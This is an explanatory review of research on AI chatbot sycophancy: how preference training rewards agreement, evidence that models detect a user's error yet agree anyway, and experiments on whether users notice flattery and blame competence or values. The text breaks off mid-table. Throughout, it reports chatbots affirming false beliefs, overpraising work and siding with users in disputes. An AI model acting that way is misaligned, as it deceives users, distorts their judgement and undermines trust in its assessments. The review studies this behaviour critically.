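# Do lay users see AI sycophancy as a failure of competence or of values?

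## What is the difference between a competence failure and a values failure?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which its developer first trains to continue text from a large collection of documents and then trains further to behave as an assistant. People ask chatbots for facts, advice, and opinions on their own ideas and work. The answers often favour the user's views or work. For example, a chatbot may agree with a mistaken claim or praise a mediocre poem. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

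A user who notices a chatbot overpraising a poem can see this as a failure of competence or of values. On a competence reading, the behaviour shows what the system cannot do, which here is judge poems well. On a values reading, it shows what the system, or the company behind it, is trying to achieve, which here is to make the user feel good and come back. The reading affects what the user does next, as it would with a friend. Someone who thinks a friend is a poor judge of poetry will stop showing that friend poems, while someone who thinks the friend is a flatterer has reason to discount the friend's opinion on everything. Few researchers have asked chatbot users directly which reading they believe, so much of the evidence comes from related questions about trust, sincerity and blame.

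### Sycophancy and hallucination

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts or good judgment support. One part of it is stance adaptation, which affects the content of a reply by shifting the system's stated position towards the user's. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, gives the example of a model that agrees with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. The other part is flattery, which affects the manner of a reply by adding praise the user has not earned. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which sounds deep but means very little. The model described it as having "a poetic, contemplative quality".

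A chatbot can agree with a user's mistake, praise the user, or do both. If a user gives 5 as the answer to a problem whose answer is 6, the chatbot may confirm the 5 without praise, correct it while calling the user fantastic, or confirm it and call the user fantastic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours.

Flattery is the harder of the two to measure, because there is no answer key for how much praise a person deserves. Vennemeyer and colleagues estimate how much praise a contribution warrants, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and count only the praise beyond that amount. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of its replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. Rates differed sharply by subject. Claude overpraised in 0.3% of chemistry replies and 41.9% of replies about moral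 reasoning. The rate for opinions on people's own plans and projects is probably closer to the rate for moral reasoning, since nobody can look up the right answer.

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. For example, a tenant asks for court rulings on withheld deposits, and the chatbot cites a case that no court ever heard. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish hallucination, which has no grounding in reality or the available data, from sycophancy, which leans towards pleasing the user but may still be accurate. A reply can be both, as when a chatbot invents a study to support the user's theory.

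### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The distinction between a competence reading and a values reading has an older relative in research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. Earlier authors had proposed anything from one to ten traits that make a party trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three:

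- Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence within some specific domain. A gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A party devoted to profit at all costs keeps to a principle, but most trusters would not accept that one.

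Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A well-meaning mentor who does not know how the company works can seriously damage the employee's career. A capable and honourable mentor with no attachment to the employee may disclose a weakness the employee has confided, because doing so serves the firm. Each trait can vary without the others, though they do not claim that the traits are unrelated.

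Flattery is hard to classify in this scheme because users may rate a flattering chatbot high on benevolence, since compliments look like goodwill, but low on integrity. And because the definition of benevolence excludes selfish profit, the same warm reply stops counting as benevolent once the user suspects a commercial motive.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) builds on an earlier adaptation of the model to automated systems, in which ability becomes performance (what the system does), integrity becomes process (how it operates), and benevolence becomes purpose (why somebody developed it). Purpose brings in the developers, who had a reason for making the machine even though it may have no goodwill of its own.

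For measurement, the most useful descendant is a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, recount how they built it. They began by asking participants to place 62 words on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity and trust of a more personal kind. They expected two clusters and found four. In a later study 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into groups of their own making, and a fifth cluster, benevolence, appeared. The clusters fall under two broad headings:

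- Performance trust is confidence that a system is capable, dependable and consistent. Sample items are "reliable", "predictable", "skilled" and "competent".
- Moral trust is confidence that a system is truthful, well-meaning and has integrity. Sample items are "sincere", "candid", "principled" and "has integrity".

Under the instructions for the first version (Ullman and Malle 2019, *MDMT*), respondents rate each item from 0 to 7 or tick "Does Not Fit". Malle and Ullman report that people tick "Does Not Fit" more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Some respondents evidently think a machine cannot be sincere or insincere, so they cannot see its failures as failures of its own values.

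People who see sycophancy as a competence failure should lose performance trust, and people who see it as a values failure should lose moral trust. The two kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), participants rated a robot as less competent and reliable over the course of an interaction, but more benevolent. Malle and Ullman acknowledge, however, that scores on the subscales usually rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5. A person who is annoyed with a chatbot may mark it down on everything, and researchers then learn little from the questionnaire about what annoyed them.

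### Four readings of one reply

A user might show a chatbot a plan for a subscription service that posts a new phone case every month and ask, "What do you think?" The plan assumes that half of website visitors will sign up, and it gives no figure for advertising. The chatbot replies that the plan is innovative and well thought through, and suggests a catchier name.

The user may later conclude that the chatbot cannot judge business plans. This interpretation treats the failure as one of competence, and it limits the loss of trust to similar tasks because ability varies by task. The chatbot may still be fine for translating a letter. A user who correctly judges which tasks the chatbot does well has good trust calibration, meaning that how much they rely on it matches how reliable it is for each task.

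The user may instead conclude that the chatbot praised the plan to please them, which would be a failure of values. People easily confuse two versions of this view. In one, the system itself is eager for approval. In the other, the company wants satisfied customers and built the chatbot to please them. A user can believe the second without believing that software wants anything. Either way, the user may suspect that the chatbot praised the letter for the same reason.

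A third user blames the prompt, reasoning that a proud founder who asks "What do you think?" is looking for praise and got it. There is some support for this. Vennemeyer and colleagues submitted the same statements with and without that question and found that adding it raised the rate of excessive praise in every model they tried, from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They suggest that a request for an opinion may lead the model to treat the user as someone seeking reassurance. Still, the question is a normal way to ask for an assessment, and a user who takes the blame for asking it puts too little of the blame on the product.

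Finally, the user may see nothing wrong. Encouragement is a reasonable response to a first draft, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that politeness and cooperative talk can resemble sycophancy while doing good. There is also no agreed standard that would show this user to be mistaken, and even experienced teachers disagree about when encouragement becomes excessive. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than thirty years of experience, to mark which replies contained excessive praise. Their agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

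These informal explanations of why a system behaves as it does are called folk theories. They differ on what went wrong and on who is to blame, and the first does not always determine the second. A user who thinks the model is incompetent may still blame the company for selling it as a business adviser. Liao and Sundar distinguish trust in the model from trust in the company that produces the system, but they warn that users cannot always separate such beliefs. A user who complains that "it just tells me what I want to hear" could mean either the model or the company.

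### How training comes to reward agreement

The technical explanation of sycophancy starts with preference training, which means training a model on human ratings of its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can give any answer a score.
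3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

If the people in step 1 tend to prefer answers that side with the user, the reward model picks up the habit, and step 3 amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and let p be the share of answers that endorse the belief before preference training. When the training pushes lightly, with strength β, their result comes to this:

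change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Preference training increases agreement whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a large set of prompts and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. The effect of preference training therefore depends on what raters prefer, and on most of these prompts it favoured correcting answers. It can still go badly wrong, as in the over-flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI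 withdrew in April 2025.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false belief. A rater may prefer the answer that seems kinder to the user, or may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct. In the second case, the root of the problem is human ignorance rather than a desire for flattery. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate the problem, because asking which response is better cannot separate better answers from more agreeable ones. This looks too pessimistic as a practical forecast, since Pandey found that Meta cut sycophancy tenfold when it retrained Llama 3.1 into Llama 3.3, using the same underlying network.

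### Able to answer, trained to please

Recent experiments suggest that a model that gives in to a user could often have given the right answer. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a test using conversations built around a user's false assumption. The researchers took each assumption out of its conversation, paired it with the correct statement, and asked the model which was true. Both models tested chose correctly more than 98% of the time overall. They also did so more than 95% of the time for conversations in which they had given in to the user on the first turn, so ignorance does not explain those failures.

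Pandey tested whether sycophantic models fail to detect a user's error, roughly as the competence reading holds, or detect it and agree anyway. He examined twelve models from five developers, all with internals open to inspection, and focused on attention heads, the small components that move information between the words of a text. In every model, many of the same heads were active when it assessed a false statement on its own and when it faced a user who believed one. He then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Its rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently control whether the model resists the user, while its grasp of the facts depends on other parts of the model.

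This is strong evidence against reading factual sycophancy as purely a competence failure, but it has limits. Pandey tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, not the large commercial chatbots most people use. He also says he uses "lying" in a mechanical sense, for a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. The main finding also doesn't cover the phone-case plan. When the model agreed with an opinion on a matter that had no factual answer, many of the same heads were involved but carried a different signal. It is still unknown whether a model that praises a bad plan contains anything like a suppressed judgment that the plan is bad.

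Competence also affects how far preference training shifts a model. In the formula above, the term p(1 − p) is largest when the model starts out evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always corrects the user. For the same gap in reward, an evenly split model shifts about 25 times as far as one that corrects the user 99 times in 100. Preference training therefore has the most effect where the model was unsure to begin with, so a model that is unsure how to judge business plans is a good candidate for learning to flatter users about theirs.

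The cause of sycophancy fits neither category well. The model can often give the right answer, which counts against incompetence. But the company may have aimed only for answers that people prefer, with flattery as a side effect. That is a failure of values if choosing a poor target and pursuing it hard counts as one, but it is much milder than the motive that the word "sycophant" suggests.

### The motive inside the word

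In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters people to gain something. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from five online dictionaries. Merriam-Webster defines a sycophant as "a servile self-seeking flatterer", and the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford entries all mention insincerity or an advantage the flatterer hopes to gain. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to ancient Athens, where it came to mean people who used false accusations for personal profit.

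As a technical term, sycophancy describes only behaviour. Du and colleagues say that human sycophancy is a deliberate social manoeuvre, while AI sycophancy emerges from training data, objectives and design choices. Shapira and colleagues exclude from their definition any mistake that a model would make even if the user had revealed no opinion. A specialist who calls a chatbot sycophantic is therefore ruling out plain ignorance but making no claim about motive. Members of the public hear the word as an accusation, so a survey that asks them whether a chatbot is "sycophantic" risks suggesting the values reading before they have thought about it.

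For several years, hardly any researchers asked lay users how they saw sycophancy. Batzner and colleagues reviewed how researchers had measured it and found five methods: giving the model a user with a stated identity, asking it "Are you sure?", planting misleading words in the question, pairing an image with a false description, and using a second language model as a judge. None of the studies measured how people perceive the behaviour. Only one used human evaluators, who rated the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues find this odd for a concept about winning human approval, and they recommend that researchers who leave out human perception use the terms "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead.

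The studies in that review date from 2022 to 2024, and the gap has since narrowed. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's conduct. Some statements in their final questionnaire describe behaviour, such as "Supported A's viewpoint". Others, such as "Prioritized getting in A's good graces", come close to naming an aim. The researchers also tried items on perceived authenticity, meaning whether the replies seem sincere or put on to please, but dropped them because the answers were not statistically consistent with the rest. Participants also judged how far they would trust the chatbot, but the researchers did not ask them why it behaved as it did or whose fault that was.

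## Do users notice that a chatbot is being sycophantic?

Users have to notice sycophancy before they can decide whether to blame the chatbot's ability or its aims. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, many participants either missed the sycophancy or noticed only that the chatbot agreed with them, and saw nothing wrong with that. They usually rated agreeable chatbots at least as highly as the alternatives on both character and ability.

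### Advice about quarrels

The best-known evidence concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines what it calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. Across eleven models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A human reader replied that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where readers had voted that the writer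 was in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum in which readers had judged the writer wrong but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of the writer's conduct or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, a live experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving somebody out or getting involved in someone else's business, and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a disapproving version of a model.

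Afterwards, participants rated how much they thought they had been in the right, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends, and how much they trusted the adviser. They rated trust on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, with four items on performance trust and six on moral trust.

The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (October 2025), which has the same title, reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. The *Science* version adds a third, with 801 participants, in which the researchers told some readers that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The figure for how much more often models affirm users changed from 50% to 49%, and the main effects in the two original experiments stayed the same.

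| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +6% | +6% |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +43% | −21% | +0.68 points | +0.68 points |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% | +8% | +9% |

The figures compare the sycophantic version with the disapproving one, and the trust scale runs from 0 to 7. The effect on amends also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

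In the live chats, participants rated the sycophantic version 0.43 points higher on performance trust and 0.45 points higher on moral trust. Users who recognised the approval as flattery should have reported less moral trust, and those who thought the model a poor judge of quarrels should have reported less performance trust, but on average participants reported more of both. The two increases may be similar partly because participants answered from a single overall impression, a known problem with this questionnaire.

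However, the added experiment shows that people can separate the two kinds of trust. Participants trusted the same words more when they believed a person, rather than an AI system, had written them, and the difference was larger for moral trust (1.09 points) than for performance trust (0.56 points). Despite their lower trust in the AI system, sycophantic replies shifted their view of the dispute by a similar amount whether they believed the adviser was a person or an AI system.

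There is also weak evidence that a reply can be too friendly. In the experiment that varied tone, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. Approval seems to have raised moral trust mainly when the reply sounded like a machine. This result was barely statistically significant, and tone made no difference to participants' views of the dispute itself.

Participants also described the adviser in their own words. Some who had talked to the sycophantic model called it "objective" or "fair", or praised it for unbiased guidance. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of reflections on the sycophantic model mentioned objectivity, against 8% for the disapproving model, a difference that was not significant. Both figures probably underestimate how many people thought the model was objective, because participants had to bring up the subject themselves.

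Participants in the experiment with the "human" and "AI" advisers were asked directly how objective their adviser was. The more objective they thought the adviser was, the more a sycophantic reply strengthened their belief that they were in the right and weakened their willingness to make amends. People can discount flattery when they suspect it, but these participants thought they were getting an impartial opinion.

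Users may miss sycophancy partly because it often involves leaving something out, and omissions are harder to spot than errors. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic model's replies raised the other person's point of view. Users could have thought of that view themselves, but nothing prompted them to.

### Approval against condemnation

The comparison in the live experiment has a serious weakness. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A good adviser would not assume either before hearing the story. The researchers had also sought out ambiguous conflicts, so the disapproving version must have condemned some people who had done little wrong. Those people had good reason to doubt both its judgment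 and its goodwill.

The gap in trust could therefore have arisen because the condemning model lost trust, rather than because the sycophantic model gained it. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, because the disapproving reply there agreed with the forum's readers, but the comparison is still between approval and blame. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that "neutral" replies often came across as implicit approval.

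Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did build a neutral comparison. GPT-4o leans towards agreement without any instruction, so they let it write a reply and then used a second pass to remove whatever validating language remained. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either this neutral version or a sycophantic one. They rated the sycophantic version higher on three kinds of support:

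- emotional support, meaning understanding and care, by 0.54 standard deviations
- esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of strengths, by 0.73
- certainty about what to do next, by 0.39

For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not significant. These ratings measure support, not trust, so they cannot show how much of the trust gap in Cheng and colleagues' work would remain under a neutral comparison. They do suggest that people see an agreeable chatbot as warmer but do not think its advice is better. People did not think the advice was worse either, as they would have if they had seen a failure of competence.

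In a further study with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues looked at conflicts like those in the *Science* experiments. After a single conversation, users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral version did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This makes it more likely that disapproval produced part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured, though they asked whether people felt in the right, which is not quite the same as blaming someone else.

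Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 participants, in which one group used no chatbot and the others had twelve conversations with one. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. At the end, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. Their ratings matched the behaviour the researchers had intended, so they could tell that a sycophantic chatbot was taking their side. Users of the sycophantic version still rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and their sense that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks.

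Users distinguished between chatbots a little better when they could compare them side by side. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labelled only A, B and C, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

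In everyday use, people rarely have such a comparison. The sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats approved of users' conduct about as often as leading commercial systems do, so it would have seemed normal to anyone used to chatbots. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users notice when a chatbot becomes more sycophantic than usual. They assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the unmodified, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions. Ratings of respect and satisfaction were higher for all three than for the fourth version, which was told to put accuracy first.

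The versions differed greatly in a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. The unmodified model ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants instead discussed matters of opinion, where a chatbot can give in without stating anything false. With about fifty people per version, the study could also have missed modest differences in the ratings.

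### Bias on the other side

Users can suspect a chatbot of bias, but they may not suspect a sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, mostly on divisive political questions. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans stated their views on gun control and then talked to GPT-4o. One group used the ordinary model. The researchers told the model to validate a second group's perspectives, and to question a third group's beliefs and introduce other perspectives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer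 model (GPT-5), and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly balanced, so the result does not simply reflect one party's distrust of AI.

Bias is closer to a failure of values than of competence, since a biased adviser may be able to give a fair answer. The researchers had instructed both the disagreeable and the sycophantic chatbots to favor one side, but participants noticed the bias only in the disagreeable one. People who believe they are right will naturally see a chatbot that supports them as accurate, and will look for a motive only when it opposes them. Accusations of bias may therefore depend more on which side a chatbot took than on how evenly it treated the evidence.

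The third experiment separated the content of sycophancy from its tone. Some chatbots supplied facts about the issue, while others validated or disagreed without giving any. One-sided facts did most to make participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. Tone is therefore a poor guide to the sycophancy that changes minds, because users can't tell that the facts are one-sided unless they know the missing ones.

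Cheng and colleagues' results on trust fit this pattern, and participants probably viewed their disapproving model with the same suspicion. The live experiment cannot show whether participants trusted the sycophantic version more because it seemed fair or because the other version seemed unfair. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that both reasons applied.

### Agreement that makes the work worse

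Perhaps users would notice sycophancy if it made them fail at a task that, unlike a quarrel or a political question, has a right answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs, one that predicts people's income and one that predicts wine quality, after the researchers had planted four errors in each. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and could consult a chatbot, which was highly sycophantic for one program and less so for the other. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of chatbots with programs, and did not tell the students that the chatbots behaved differently.

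Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model identified each student's misunderstandings from their messages and passed them to the chatbot that was answering. The high-sycophancy chatbot was instructed to support the student's beliefs. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no such instruction and tended to correct mistakes. The two were about equally able, scoring 82% and 80% on standard test questions in college computer science.

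On average, students using the low-sycophancy chatbot closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. Students using the high-sycophancy chatbot closed 5%, which was not reliably better than no improvement. The low-sycophancy chatbot also weakened students' wrong beliefs, but the high-sycophancy one did not. Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in their correct beliefs. One student asked the high-sycophancy chatbot a misguided question, received code for an irrelevant fix, and spent several rounds trying to make that code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

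Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly, though with only 24 people, the study may have missed differences smaller than medium size. Students did rate the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas, for how much the program improved, and for how engaged they were in the task. They noticed that the session with it had gone better but did not conclude that the other chatbot was less reliable.

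In interviews afterwards, Bo and colleagues asked whether the students had noticed any difference between the chatbots:

- Seven of the 24 described one related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas.
- Five noticed something else, such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations.
- Twelve noticed no difference.

Neither how often students used chatbots nor how much they knew about machine learning predicted who would notice sycophancy. One student said that wrong answers are easy to identify in a field you know well. This is plausible, but the study could hardly test it because all the students were novices.

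Asked about chatbots in real life, twelve students described them as giving inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing, but only four of those twelve were among the seven who noticed the sycophancy in the experiment. Knowing that chatbots flatter people evidently does not mean users will recognise it while absorbed in a task. One student explained that people who are deep in their own thoughts carry on in the same direction without realising it. Some users deliberately test chatbots for sycophancy, and people on Reddit report methods for doing so, but the students were focused on fixing a program.

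The interviews also contain early signs of both readings. Three students linked an upbeat, agreeable tone with poor answers and took it as a warning that the chatbot might be making things up, which is close to a competence reading. Another had changed ChatGPT's settings to ask for honesty instead of validation, without success, and concluded that such systems "seem deeply programmed to validate". This is closer to a values reading, though the student did not say what purpose the programming served. Two others liked a friendly tone because it encouraged them to ask questions.

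One student did see a failure of competence, but in the low-sycophancy chatbot, which had given correct advice. The student believed that the income program was not overfitting, which means learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability, because "overfitting may not be the problem but [the chatbot] said it was". Rathje and colleagues' participants suspected disagreeable chatbots of bias, so in both cases disagreement led users to perceive a fault, whether or not there was one.

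### "It could have been the way I prompted"

Many of the students who noticed a difference between the sessions credited or blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Bo and colleagues do not say how many students reasoned this way.

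The students' logs are evidence against this explanation. Students put questions containing misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on the two about equally often, but the low-sycophancy chatbot was much more likely to correct an equally mistaken question. The students' explanation is still partly right, because the chatbots were built to differ only when a student had revealed a mistaken belief, and the phrasing of a request can affect how much praise a chatbot gives. But people who ask for help with a problem they don't understand can hardly be expected to phrase the question as if they understood it.

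Self-blame also gives a user no reason to be more careful next time, whereas blaming the chatbot's competence or values would. A person who concludes that they asked badly will rephrase the question and trust the next answer as much as the last. On a questionnaire, they will report the same trust in the chatbot as someone who noticed nothing.

Noticing sycophancy therefore takes more than noticing agreement, which Ibrahim and colleagues' participants could report well enough. Users must also judge that the agreement was excessive, which is hard because people often ask for advice when they cannot judge the answer themselves. They must then attribute the excess to the chatbot rather than to their own question. Of the 24 students in Bo and colleagues' study, seven described something like sycophancy. One of the seven remarked that they had not asked for alternative ideas and so had not received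 any, and another added that their own prompting might have been the cause. That leaves at most five students who clearly saw a failure in the sycophantic chatbot that they could classify as one of competence or of values.

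## When flattery is obvious, do people doubt the system's ability or its sincerity?

Most participants in the experiments above missed the sycophancy or mistook it for fairness. Other researchers have made it more obvious, by adding heavy praise or by asking people directly whether a reply seemed meant to please. People in these studies mainly doubt the chatbot's sincerity, but they also tend to rate its expertise or its information lower. It is hard to tell whether the lower ratings reflect a separate complaint or part of the same one.

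### How people judge flatterers

*The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), a psychology study of how people judge human flatterers, found that people intensely dislike someone who is pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates, and see that person as "slimy". Participants suspected an ulterior motive as soon as they saw someone being pleasant to a superior, and unpleasantness towards a subordinate confirmed the suspicion.

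Chatbot users rarely get this kind of confirmation, because they see only their own conversations. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. Without special instructions, the model told both parties in 25% of the pairs that they were not in the wrong. When told to be strongly sycophantic, it did so in 63%. Anyone who read both replies would have good reason to doubt them, but each party to a real quarrel would normally see only one.

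Marketing researchers call what people know about such tactics "persuasion knowledge." *Beyond Skepticism* takes its definition from Friestad and Wright, who described it in 1994 as personal knowledge about persuasion attempts, which consumers develop and use whenever they believe they are the target of one. A shopper who has learned that sales assistants praise every jacket can discount the next compliment, but only if it first occurs to the shopper that the assistant may have a motive.

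In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied when people use what they know about persuasion to judge a salesperson. When an ulterior motive came easily to mind, both customers and observers used this knowledge. When the motive was less obvious, mentally busy customers used it less, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than unoccupied observers did. Chatbot users are often busy in the same way, as were the students who were trying to fix a program while their chatbot agreed with their mistakes.

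Recognising a persuasion tactic can lead to distrust, but *Beyond Skepticism* found in four studies that it can also make the persuader more credible. For instance, a customer may recognise a money-back guarantee as a sales tactic and still think it shows confidence in the product. Similarly, a user may notice that a chatbot is being encouraging and approve of it.

People who receive flattery also have less reason to question it than people who watch. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) explains that compliments fit the good opinion most people already have of themselves, so recipients often fail to examine the flatterer's motives. Observers, who don't get the pleasure of being praised, tend to see the praise as strategic. In the paper's experiments with 4,612 people, observers thought less of leaders who granted favours to flatterers, and saw them as naive and less competent.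 Obvious flattery can therefore raise doubts about competence, but in these experiments the doubts were about the leader who fell for it.

The first researchers to test flattery from a computer found that people enjoyed it even when they knew it was empty. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task and receive sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments did not depend on their work. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and viewed the computer more favourably than the generic feedback group did. Their responses resembled those of the sincere praise group.

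These participants knew the praise carried no information, but they had little reason to think the computer, or anyone behind it, wanted something from them. Persuasion knowledge concerns motives, and people can more easily imagine a motive for a commercial chatbot whose maker wants them to keep using it. Results from 1997 may therefore understate how suspicious people are of flattery from today's products.

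Recognising flattery may offer only limited protection against it. *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, a digest from the American Marketing Association, summarises experiments that Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta published in 2010. In one, described by their university, HKUST in Hong Kong, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. When a motive was obvious, people discounted the compliments in their considered opinions, but their initial favourable reaction persisted and had more influence than those opinions on what followed. A user who rates a flattering chatbot as insincere may therefore still be drawn to it, and most research on chatbots would miss this because it records only considered opinions.

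### Compliments from a chatbot that changes its position

The most informative experiment on sincerity separated flattery from stance adaptation. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They chose this topic because opinions were fairly evenly divided in a preliminary survey, with 45% positive, 40% negative and 15% neutral. Conversations averaged about six minutes.

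Sun and Wang compared four versions of a chatbot, all drawing on the same information about self-driving cars, and each participant talked to only one. Every version began with a balanced overview of the benefits and risks and then asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions adapted to that opinion, giving only benefits to supporters and only risks to sceptics, while the other two continued to present both sides. One version of each type also paid compliments, such as "That's an excellent point!", while the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

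Sun and Wang then measured perceived authenticity by asking participants to judge three statements about the chatbot: that its responses "felt artificial", that its messages "seemed insincere", and that it was "pretending something just to please its users". Agreeing with the third statement comes close to seeing a failure of values. They reversed the scores, so a higher number on the 1 to 7 scale means greater perceived authenticity.

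| | Adapts to the user's opinion | Continues to give both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without compliments | 4.09 | 3.71 |

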